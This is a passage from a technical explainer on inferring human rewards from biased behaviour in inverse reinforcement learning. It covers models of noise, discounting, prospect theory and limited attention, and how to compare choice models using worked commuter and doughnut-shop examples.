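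*Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, derives eight biases from this equation by changing one part at a time.

| Bias | Change to the equation | Setting with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replace the maximum with an average weighted by exp(β × Q-value) | β infinite |
| Short horizon | Apply the formula only h times, so later rewards count for nothing | h infinite |
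| Heavy discounting | Lower γ | γ at its true value |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + γV with (r + V)/(1 + kV) | k = 0 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply P by exp(ω(r + γV)) and rescale | ω = 0 |
| Illusion of control | Raise P to the power n and rescale | n = 1 |
| Prospect bias | Replace a gain x with log(1 + x) and a loss x with −c log(1 + x) | None |
| Attention to peaks | Replace r + γV with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | None |

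Suppose a route is worth 10 points on half of all evenings and 0 on the others. An optimist with ω = 0.1 plans as if the chance of getting 10 points were 73%, and a pessimist with ω = −0.1 plans as if it were 27%. Someone with an illusion of control of n = 2 treats an 80% chance as a 94% chance.

The same equation can model false beliefs if the analyst replaces P with the probabilities the person believes. If the commuter thinks roadworks have cut the value of route A from 10 to 5, they will choose B 98% of the time under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. An observer who assumes the commuter knows the real travel times will infer that B is four points better than A, when it is actually one point worse.

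### Walking past a doughnut shop

In the most common version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay d has a weight of 1/(1 + kd). The reward's value falls steeply at first, then more slowly as the delay grows, which can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer.

Suppose someone is walking to a café for dinner. The short way takes six minutes and passes a doughnut shop after four. A detour takes seven minutes and avoids the shop. Dinner at the café is worth 10 points, doughnuts are worth 6, and k is 1 per minute. (Few people are this impatient, but it keeps the numbers simple.)

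At the start, the café is worth 10/7, or 1.43, by the short way and 1.25 by the detour, while the doughnuts are worth 1.2. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth the full 6 points and the café, now two minutes away, is worth only 3.3. A naive walker doesn't foresee this change, so sets out for the café by the short way and ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated walker knows that the short way leads to doughnuts, so takes the detour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a "resolute" type, who keeps to the original plan and walks past the shop.

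Under exponential discounting, each minute of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, so the walker would never change their mind. It is the only form of discounting with this property. The hyperbolic formula in the table also produces no reversal when each option has a single reward. It makes a reward R after d steps worth R/(1 + kdR), whose reciprocal is 1/R + kd. Moving both rewards one step closer lowers both reciprocals by k, so their order stays the same. To model temptation, the analyst has to measure delays from the present, as in the café example.

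An observer who sees the naive walker enter the shop that evening might compare the true reward with one that swaps the two values, making doughnuts worth 10 and the café 6. An observer who assumes the plain Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and no discounting gets odds of 107 to 1 in favour of the swapped reward. One who uses the same β but accounts for the hyperbolic discounting gets odds of only 1.5 to 1, because someone who prefers the café would probably have entered the shop too.

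More data would not help the first observer. At β = 1, the naive walker enters the shop 93.5% of the times they reach it. Anyone who fits the plain Boltzmann rule to these choices will conclude that doughnuts are 2.7 points better than the café, when they are 4 points worse.

Hyperbolic discounting may be rational. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) mentions a theory in which a future reward may disappear at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. If the person's uncertainty about this rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance that the reward survives a delay d is 1/(1 + kd), which is the hyperbolic discount curve. But someone who reasons this way would lower their estimate of the rate as the reward continued to survive, and would become more patient. The theory can therefore justify the curve, but it can't explain why people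 give in to a temptation they had planned to resist once it is close.

### The unused gym membership

A correct model of discounting may still leave the reward undetermined. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow one step later have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person joins. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

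A second person gets 1 point from owning a gym membership, loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing afterwards. Joining is again worth 1 and exercising −1, so the two people behave identically at every value of β. However, getting them to exercise would help the first person and make the second worse off.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in nearly every environment where the task ends after a limited number of steps. Each reward there has a counterpart that leads to exactly the same behaviour but to a different best policy for a helper who discounts differently. The proof applies whenever the person and the helper value the next step differently, even if both discount exponentially. Observing the person in other situations can reduce the ambiguity. For example, if the gym offered a slightly cheaper membership that obliged members to exercise, only the first person would prefer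 it.

### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's reward, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or without discounting) together. They tested it on short walks through a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one walk, the agent heads for the café but turns into the farther doughnut branch on the way. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch. The program infers that the agent either chooses very noisily, or is naive and values the café somewhat more than doughnuts, but not enough to resist them.

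These walkers were not real, so the researchers used human judgement as the standard. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either this walk or one with a detour around the shop, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing earlier walks. The three most common types of explanation matched the program's top three, but both the people and the program favoured explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences over those based on temptation.

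The third experiment is closest to reward inference. Its 50 participants saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and take the detour to the café once. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, and 54% of the participants thought it did. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 points, but it should be about 14 for 50 people who each answered once. Either way, the participants may have been evenly split. The first two experiments show more clearly that people use temptation to explain behaviour, but none of the three can show that these explanations are correct.

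### Looking a few steps ahead

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a model of short-sighted planning on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model combines several policies that share one reward function but differ in how many steps of reward they add up explicitly. Each policy uses a learned estimate for later rewards instead of ignoring them. The current situation determines how much weight each policy gets. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched the person's action in episodes held back from training.

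| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard long horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One short horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several horizons, fixed mix within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several horizons, mix varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Shortening the horizon accounts for most of the gain in the road-crossing task, and letting the mix vary accounts for about half of the gain in the highway task. A varying mix gives the model more freedom to fit behaviour, so the highway result doesn't prove that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Despite these gains, imitation still predicts behaviour best.

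Although the full model made better predictions, its rewards were not very different from the standard model's. The average correlation between them was about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, about the same as between two training runs of the same method.

### A yellow light and a tower of cups

The Boltzmann rule can't explain why most people would choose the worse of two options. At any β, it gives the worse option a probability of at most one half. But people often choose the option with the lower average payoff when it is safer. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, therefore put prospect theory, the theory that Stott and others fitted to gambles, inside the Boltzmann rule so that robots could predict such choices. Their model changes how people perceive both rewards and probabilities:

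$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda(-x)^{b} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

If a and b are below 1, a person becomes less sensitive to differences as amounts grow. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, and an η below 1 exaggerates small probabilities. With η = 0.6, for example, a 5% chance counts as 13%. The exponent η can differ between gains and losses. The model weights each perceived value by its perceived probability and uses the sum in the Boltzmann rule in place of the average reward. The prospect bias in the earlier table changes only the rewards, not the probabilities.

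In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving up to a yellow light. Running a red light carried a $500 fine, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was better on average. The prospect model fitted these choices much better than the Boltzmann rule. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which made stopping the better choice, the two models fitted about equally well.

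In another task, people and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable tower. With a = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower has a value of 4.5 in the prospect model and the unstable one 2.0. When ten people did the task in a laboratory, they built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that predicted this preference reached for the same cup as its partner less often than a robot that assumed Boltzmann choices, and the pair finished faster.

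The comparisons of fit in these two tasks are weak evidence of which model is right, because Kwon and colleagues apparently measured fit on the same choices they had used to set the parameters. The prospect model includes the Boltzmann rule as a special case and has five more parameters, so its best fit can't be worse. For a third task, which gave better evidence, the researchers fitted both models to 17 people's moves in one maze and used them to predict the same people's moves in another. The prospect model predicted significantly better. In the second maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, while 15 avoided a path with a small risk of a large loss even though it was better on average. Exaggerating small probabilities can explain both choices.

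Even if a model predicts people's choices well, we can't tell from it whether avoiding risk is a mistake. Building the stable tower earns an average of only one point less, and someone who dislikes uncertainty may think the certainty is worth losing that point. If so, the caution belongs in the reward, and a robot that tried to correct it would be working against its partner.

### Players who misjudge the controls

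Someone can plan well and still fail because they misunderstand how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such misunderstandings from tasks in which the goal is known. They assume people follow the Boltzmann rule, using Q-values based on their own beliefs about what each action does, and search for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable.

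One task is not enough to infer what a player believes each button does. If the player always tries to reach the same target, their actions fit the absurd belief that every button leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They can also assume that the player's beliefs are fairly close to reality.

The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made most sense if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that works out where the player expects a thruster to take the craft and fires whichever thruster will bring it closest to there. With the assistant, players crashed less and succeeded significantly more often.

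This shows that the estimated beliefs are useful, but it doesn't show that players held them. A player with slow reactions might produce the same pattern while knowing how fast the game runs. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would make landing easier whatever the player believed.

One simulation tested reward inference on a person moving around a grid with scrambled controls, where pressing "left" might move them down. An observer who assumed that the person knew the controls failed to learn the reward, but one who first estimated the person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards then learned accurate rewards on new tasks. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than guessing, but much worse than this two-stage method.

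People may also plan with a simplified picture of the world because they overlook part of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice and drives over two icy patches about equally often. The researchers tried to reproduce this behaviour with a model of a driver who notices everything, fitting β, a tremble rate, a discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The best-fitting driver was noisier than the original, sometimes missed the destination and mostly avoided the second patch. Fitting the reward and two kinds of noise therefore could not replace modelling what the driver overlooked.

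### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfect chooser. Chan and colleagues give the example of a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one beyond a hole. A perfect chooser always goes round the hole to the larger reward. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth anything to them, so their path shows whether they value it.

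They measure this with mutual information, the average amount by which knowing someone's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward. In one of their proofs, a person chooses between an action worth nothing and an action worth θ points, where θ is a positive whole number. A perfect chooser always takes the second action, which reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so the policy reveals θ exactly. In practice, an observer sees only a sample of choices. At β = 1, the probability is 99.3% if θ is 5 and 99.8% if θ is 6, and an observer would typically need more than a thousand choices to favour the correct value by 20 to 1.

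Their simulations used only 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and gave the observer the exact bias and 64 candidate rewards. After 30 observed steps, all of the eight biases except the prospect bias had at least one setting that led to better inferences than optimal behaviour. Extreme settings often made inference worse.

They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the observer gave the true reward a geometric mean probability of 50%. With seven steps, this fell to 25%, no better than guessing. The seven-step driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, while the short-sighted one swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough.

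*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a similar effect without any bias. When people choose between two actions with incomplete information, their preferences are easier to identify if the decision is more uncertain, because someone who knows the right answer does not reveal which kind of mistake they would rather risk.

These advantages depend on the observer knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer instead assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than any difference in how informative the biases were. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted person goes to the small reward because the large one is out of sight, and the Boltzmann observer concludes that the large one can't be much better. A fixed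 β of 10 is a harsh test, though, since fitting β to the simulated person might have prevented some of this overconfidence.

Observers with only an approximate model of the bias often did much better than the Boltzmann observer. Some assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong parameter, and others mistook a short horizon for heavy discounting or the reverse. The doughnut example suggests why. The table shows how strongly one evening at the shop supports the mistaken view that the walker prefers doughnuts, for observers who assume different values of k.

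| Assumed k | Odds in favour of "prefers doughnuts" |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain Boltzmann) | 107 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 to 1 |

The odds fall sharply once k exceeds one third, because the observer then expects a café lover to give in at the door. Above that threshold, the exact value of k makes little difference. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people with one bias each, so it remains uncertain how well an approximate model would work for a real person with several biases.

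### Noise and too many explanations

A model of a bias still needs a model of noise. The bias changes the Q-values, and the Boltzmann rule then turns them into choice probabilities. Evans, Kwon, Reddy and their colleagues combine the two this way, and Skalse and Abate define Boltzmann versions of their naive, sophisticated and resolute types. Without noise, a naive walker with k = 1 would always give in at the shop door, so one evening of resistance would permanently rule out the true reward. An analyst could also use a tremble as the noise model.

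Noise and bias are alternative explanations for the same choices, so assumptions about one affect conclusions about the other. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, their program assigned a higher probability to the agent preferring the café.

Each added bias also gives the analyst another way to explain away a choice. The walker may have entered the doughnut shop because they like doughnuts, discount hyperbolically, can't see as far as the café, believe that it is closed or are pessimistic about finding a table. With enough possible biases, almost any reward will fit the walker's choice. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, and their result applies here too.

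Some biases are also hard to measure even when the analyst knows the reward and has the right model. The study of inattentive drivers simulated 1,000 people with different tendencies to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The researchers could estimate the tendencies for ice and cones well from 125 drives per person, but not the tendency for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that nearly everyone attended to the relevant ones, whatever their bias.

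An observer can tell the explanations apart only in situations where they predict different choices. If the walker still buys doughnuts after a friend calls to say that the café is open and has a free table, the reason can't be a false belief or pessimism. If they skip the shop whenever they have to order an hour ahead, they probably don't prefer doughnuts either.

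## How to compare choice models on demonstrations

To compare choice models, an analyst needs situations in which the models predict different choices, and a fair way to score the predictions. If the reward is unknown, a poor model can still fit the choices when paired with the wrong reward, as when an observer whose model leaves out temptation concludes that the walker loves doughnuts. Comparisons therefore work best on tasks whose reward the analyst knows. The analyst can then use the best-scoring model to infer the reward on other tasks.

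### Setting the reward

Experimenters usually set the reward by giving points for outcomes and paying people for the points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, reanalysed two experiments in which people repeatedly chose between virtual slot machines. One paid participants $1.50 whatever they scored, so only the instructions gave them a reason to care about points. The other paid a fixed fee plus 5 cents for every 100 points. Someone in the first experiment who wants to finish quickly may choose sensibly by their own standards, but the analyst will record this as noise.

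Paying participants in money has the drawback that twice the money is rarely worth twice as much to them. On the AXRP podcast, Filan described paying them in lottery tickets instead. In expected utility theory, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one because they double the chance of winning. This works only until the participant holds all the tickets. It also assumes that people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, and the gamble studies suggest that many don't.

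Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to design experiments so that they can see the effect they are looking for in simple statistics before they fit any model. For example, to separate Boltzmann errors from trembles, an experimenter could make route C ten minutes slower than the best route on some days and twenty minutes slower on others.

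They also recommend putting as much effort into fitting rival models as one's own. The Overcooked comparison fell short because the researchers fixed the Boltzmann rule's β in advance. Another useful rival is a model of someone who presses buttons at random, since some participants do that.

### One hundred drives

Suppose a commuter who cares only about time makes 100 drives. Routes A, B and C are again worth 10, 9 and 0, and the commuter takes A 73 times, B 22 times and C 5 times. For each model, the analyst looks for the parameter values that maximize the log-likelihood.

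The drives earned 73 × 10 + 22 × 9 = 928 points in total, so the log-likelihood of the Boltzmann rule is

$$\log L(\beta) = 928\,\beta - 100\,\log\big(e^{10\beta} + e^{9\beta} + 1\big)$$

The likelihood of the Boltzmann rule is highest when the model's average reward per drive equals the observed average of 9.28, which happens at β = 0.29. The mixture fits best when it gives route A a probability of 73%, so ε is about 0.41. For the Boltzmann rule with a tremble, nearly all the drives on C have to be trembles. A tremble picks each route equally often, so the tremble rate is three times 5%, or 0.15. Subtracting five trembles from each route leaves 68 drives on A and 17 on B, which is odds of 4 to 1, so β = log 4, or 1.39.

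| Model | Fitted parameters | A | B | C | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −109.9 | 219.7 |
| Boltzmann | β = 0.29 | 55.5% | 41.5% | 3.1% | −79.8 | 161.7 |
| Mixture | ε = 0.41 | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% | −77.0 | 156.1 |
| Boltzmann with tremble | β = 1.39, ε = 0.15 | 73% | 22% | 5% | −71.3 | 146.5 |

The last column is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which equals 2k − 2 log L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and log L is the log-likelihood. Lower is better. The 2k term penalises extra parameters because they can never make the best fit worse, and part of any improvement comes from matching chance patterns that won't recur. Each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than one to be worth including. Adding a tremble to the Boltzmann rule raises it by 8.6, well above that threshold. Carbone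 and Hey's deduction of one per parameter from the log-likelihood gives the same ranking as AIC.

The combined model's win is less impressive than it looks, because the model has two parameters and three probabilities that add up to one leave only two numbers to fit. The crude rule that depends only on the ranking of the routes would have the same log-likelihood and the same AIC if the analyst changed its frequencies from 70/25/5 to 73/22/5, although it implies something quite different about how the commuter chooses.

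### How five drives lower β

The plain Boltzmann rule predicts that the commuter will take B on about 41 of the 100 drives, nearly twice the actual number, because of the five drives on C. Without them, the best β would be 1.20, which gives a drive on C a probability of about 1 in 200,000. At that β, the five drives together lower the log-likelihood by 61 points. Fitting all 100 drives lowers β to 0.29, which reduces that loss to 17 points but lowers the log-likelihood of the other 95 drives by 11. Even a single drive on C would have lowered β from 1.20 to 0.72.

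The fitted β is therefore a poor measure of how well this commuter compares good routes. If C closed, the plain rule would predict that the commuter takes A rather than B 57% of the time. In the data, the commuter took A on 77% of the drives that used A or B.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted a version of the Boltzmann rule to a program that played a game with two slot machines using the ε-greedy rule (the mixture model). The program treated the machine with the best average payout so far as the best option. The fitted rule also included a bonus for machines with uncertain payouts and another for repeating the last choice.

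| Share of random choices, ε | Fitted β | Fitted uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.1 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that β falls steadily as random choices become more common, so it tracks randomness even though the model is wrong. But the size of the fall is misleading. At ε = 0.1 the program still picked the machine it rated best on at least nine rounds in ten, yet β fell to less than a sixth of its earlier value. The estimates of the uncertainty bonus are more misleading. The program ignores uncertainty, but an analyst who took these estimates literally would conclude that it avoids uncertain machines at one tremble rate and seeks them out at another.

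### Predicting choices after a change

A better test is to fit the models to some of the choices and score how well they predict the rest. This test needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a parameter that only matched chance patterns will make the new predictions worse. But if the new drives use the same three routes with the same values, the ranking rule and the Boltzmann rule with a tremble will still score the same.

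Suppose new traffic lights add two minutes to route B, so it is now worth 7. The analyst keeps the fitted parameters and predicts the next 100 drives. The last column below shows the log-likelihood if the commuter then takes the three routes 88, 7 and 5 times.

| Model | A (10) | B (7) | C (0) | Log-likelihood of new drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 67.8% | 28.4% | 3.7% | −59.4 |
| Mixture | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% | −51.7 |
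| Ranking rule | 73% | 22% | 5% | −53.3 |
| Boltzmann with tremble | 88.7% | 6.3% | 5% | −44.9 |

These choices break the tie by a wide margin. If the commuter had instead kept taking the routes 73, 22 and 5 times, the ranking rule would have scored 13 points higher. Here, a two-minute change on one road helps more in telling the models apart than another hundred drives under the old conditions.

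The analyst should choose which data to hold back from fitting based on what the model is for. Holding back a few of a person's recorded drives tests how well the model predicts familiar choices by that person. Testing predictions for strangers requires holding back all the data from some people. If the model is meant to infer rewards that still apply in new situations, the analyst has to hold back whole tasks.

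Zhang and colleagues tested each model on people whose choices had not been used to fit it. In the experiment with the fixed payment, 45 people each played 20 short games with two slot machines. The plain Boltzmann rule gave a new person's choices a geometric mean probability of 67.5%. Adding the uncertainty bonus raised this to 70.8%, and adding the repetition bonus as well raised it to 71.5%. So some of the choices the plain rule treated as noise were people trying the machine they knew less about.

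### Whether 100 choices are enough

A comparison can pick the wrong model even when the right one is among the candidates. To find out how often this happens, researchers simulate choices from each model, fit every model to each simulated dataset, and count how often the comparison picks the model that generated the data. They call this model recovery and usually present the counts in a grid called a confusion matrix.

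We can work out some of the entries for the commuter example without a simulation. If the commuter follows the mixture with ε = 0.41, B and C are equally common in the long run, but in about 8% of records of 100 drives, B will by chance be far enough ahead that AIC wrongly selects the Boltzmann rule with a tremble. A commuter with β = 1.39 who trembles on only 2% of drives is harder to identify. About half of that commuter's 100-drive records contain no drive on C, and AIC then selects the plain Boltzmann rule. With a tremble rate of 15%, fewer than 1% of records would contain no drive on C.

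Model recovery depends on the parameter values used in the simulation. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of learning, simulated 200 virtual participants for each model with parameters from a broad range. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* instead simulated its 12 models with the values fitted to its actual participants. Using fitted values is a more relevant check on a particular experiment, because models that are easy to tell apart over a broad range may be nearly identical at the values real people have.

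Researchers can test the parameters in the same way. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between the simulated and recovered values of two parameters in its best model. Correlations like these show that the fitting works if the model is right, but they give no evidence that the model is right.

One hundred choices often leave the parameters quite uncertain. Given the commuter's five drives on C, the tremble rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 34%, and β could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.0. These rough 95% ranges assume that the model is correct and the rewards are known.

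In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox (2007) simulated people with fixed tastes choosing between gambles, fitted the true model to 100 choices by each person, and predicted 50 choices over new amounts of money. The true choice probabilities could explain 60% to 70% of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer gamble, but the fitted probabilities explained barely 10%. Each person's share of safe choices in the first 100 questions was a better predictor than the fitted probabilities. The problem was worse for rank-dependent utility, which has more parameters, and worst for random preference models.

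A model fitted to one person may be correct even if it predicts that person's choices badly in a new task. A common remedy is to fit the model to everyone together while letting its parameters differ between people. Zhang and colleagues assume that each person's β comes from a bell curve whose centre and width they estimate from the whole group. If someone's choices provide little information about β, their estimate stays near the group average. In a test on 100 simulated people making 300 choices each, the method estimated the average β as 0.171, close to the true value of 0.168. But inferring one person's reward requires that person's β, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee that each individual estimate is accurate.

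### Models without noise

Some models of limited rationality have no noise. In a shortlisting model, a person eliminates options by one criterion and picks from the rest by another. In a limited-attention model, they pick their favourite among the options they notice. These models give no probabilities, so an analyst can't compare log-likelihoods but can check whether any version of the model fits all of a person's choices and, if none does, how many choices would have to change for one to fit.

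Even with only four options, there are about 630 million combinations of a preference ranking and a pattern of attention, which makes it difficult to check each one separately. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) instead uses constraint programming, in which a solver uses each choice to rule out many combinations at once.

For example, suppose someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. No single ranking fits these choices. In a shortlisting model, the choice of x over y means that y can't eliminate x at the first stage. The other choices rule out eliminations in the same way, until the only ones still possible are x eliminating y and y eliminating z. This leaves the solver only a handful of first-stage criteria to consider. In one solution, y eliminates z at the first stage, and the person prefers z to x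 and x to y at the second.

Akgün and Gerasimou tested three models on two experiments in which people chose among knitted dresses or ponchos from many different menus. A fixed ranking explained every choice by 70% of the people in the dress experiment and 50% in the poncho experiment. The table covers the other 82 people in the dress experiment and 167 in the poncho experiment. It also shows how often each model perfectly fitted random choices by simulated people, which measures how permissive the model is. The overwhelming-choice model is a variant of limited attention in which people may overlook options on a large menu that they would notice on a smaller one.

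| Model | People, dresses | Random choosers, dresses | People, ponchos | Random choosers, ponchos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting (strictest version) | 5% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |

The limited-attention model explains everyone in the poncho experiment, but this is no evidence for the model because it also explains every random chooser. Permissiveness counts against a model here, as extra parameters do in AIC. A good fit can also leave the person's preferences unclear. In the dress experiment, the limited-attention model had an average of 1,932 compatible explanations for each person it fitted. Keeping only the explanations in which the person notices as much as possible cut this to about eight.

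Assuming that each person has a fixed ranking and makes a few mistakes usually left only one or two possible rankings. Among people who broke the rules of perfect choice, this model fitted 68% in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment better than would be plausible if they had chosen at random. None of the limited-attention fits passed this test. A stable preference with some noise is therefore still a reasonable description of many people who break these rules. However, the method needs choices from many overlapping menus, which recorded demonstrations seldom provide.

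### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Some models would remain tied even with unlimited data. The fitted Boltzmann rule with a tremble has β = 1.39 and rewards of (10, 9, 0). The choice probabilities are exactly the same for a commuter with β = −1.39 and rewards of (0, 1, 10), who wants a long drive but tends to pick the shorter ones. Both models have a log-likelihood of −71.3, and new drives could not separate them if the rewards reverse in the same way on every route.

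Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy completely and has to split it into the two parts. For a commuter who always takes the fastest route, the possible splits include:

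| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what is best | Likes short drives |
| Does what is worst | Likes long drives |
| Takes the fastest route whatever the reward | None |
| Does what is best at each moment | Gets one point for each action this commuter would take anyway |

Every possible reward fits the demonstrations, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it. Being careful doesn't protect an assistant that has no other information. Whatever policy it follows, there is a compatible reward under which its loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

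Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the contrived ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that contains a planner and a reward can generate the person's behaviour by applying one to the other, so the shortest program for the behaviour alone is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation of it. The explanation in the third row of the table needs only that program and a blank reward, so it is always close to the simplest available, as is the one in the fourth row. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, adds only a couple of instructions.

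The length of these additions depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest program. They assume a reasonable language, though no one has a fully satisfactory definition of "reasonable". Small differences in length can matter, since a common form of simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the proof doesn't show that the difference would favour the true reward, and in most ordinary languages finding a minimum takes about as much code as finding a maximum.

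They also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason is that human biases are hard to describe exactly. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and philosophers and economists have never found a simple procedure to settle it.

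These are good reasons to think that the true explanation is complicated. But the conjecture also requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour, and human behaviour is complicated too. If people really act by pursuing wants with flawed planning, the shortest program might do the same. The absurd explanations would then have to contain that program, so they would not be simpler than the true one. The true explanation would still be nearly tied with them, so the observer would need some assumption beyond simplicity.

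The assumption can be fairly modest. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018) discusses the program that Evans and colleagues used to interpret walks past a doughnut shop. The program considered only six kinds of planner, none of which tried to do badly. With so few possibilities, its success is unsurprising. Even so, it could not always tell whether a walker's choices were due to noise or naivety.

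An experimenter who pays participants also has to assume that they want the money. Asking them what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and the experimenter has to assume that the answers are honest and well informed. Few people would object to either assumption in an ordinary experiment, but neither comes from the data.

### Learning how a person plans

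If a few assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd explanations, perhaps a computer can learn the rest of the planner from data, without a list of biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around small grids. They assumed that each person plans in the same way on every grid, and combined this with one of two further assumptions:

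- **Known rewards:** the observer knows what the person wanted on some of the grids.
- **Near-optimality:** the person plans reasonably well.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs the probability of each action. They trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards until it reproduced the person's actions. They then froze the network and, on 1,000 other grids, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the person's actions.

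When the rewards were unknown, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. Then they adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's actions on all 8,000 grids. Starting from a perfect planner makes the network unlikely to become one that seeks the worst outcome. In his interview with Filan, Shah agreed that a direct penalty for moving away from the perfect planner might be better. When the perfect planner is only a starting point, the strength of the assumption that the person plans nearly perfectly depends on technical details such as how long training lasts.

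The simulated people included perfect planners, short-sighted planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and people who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. The last three columns are for the versions without noise.

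| Method | All simulated people | Perfect | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 77.1% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
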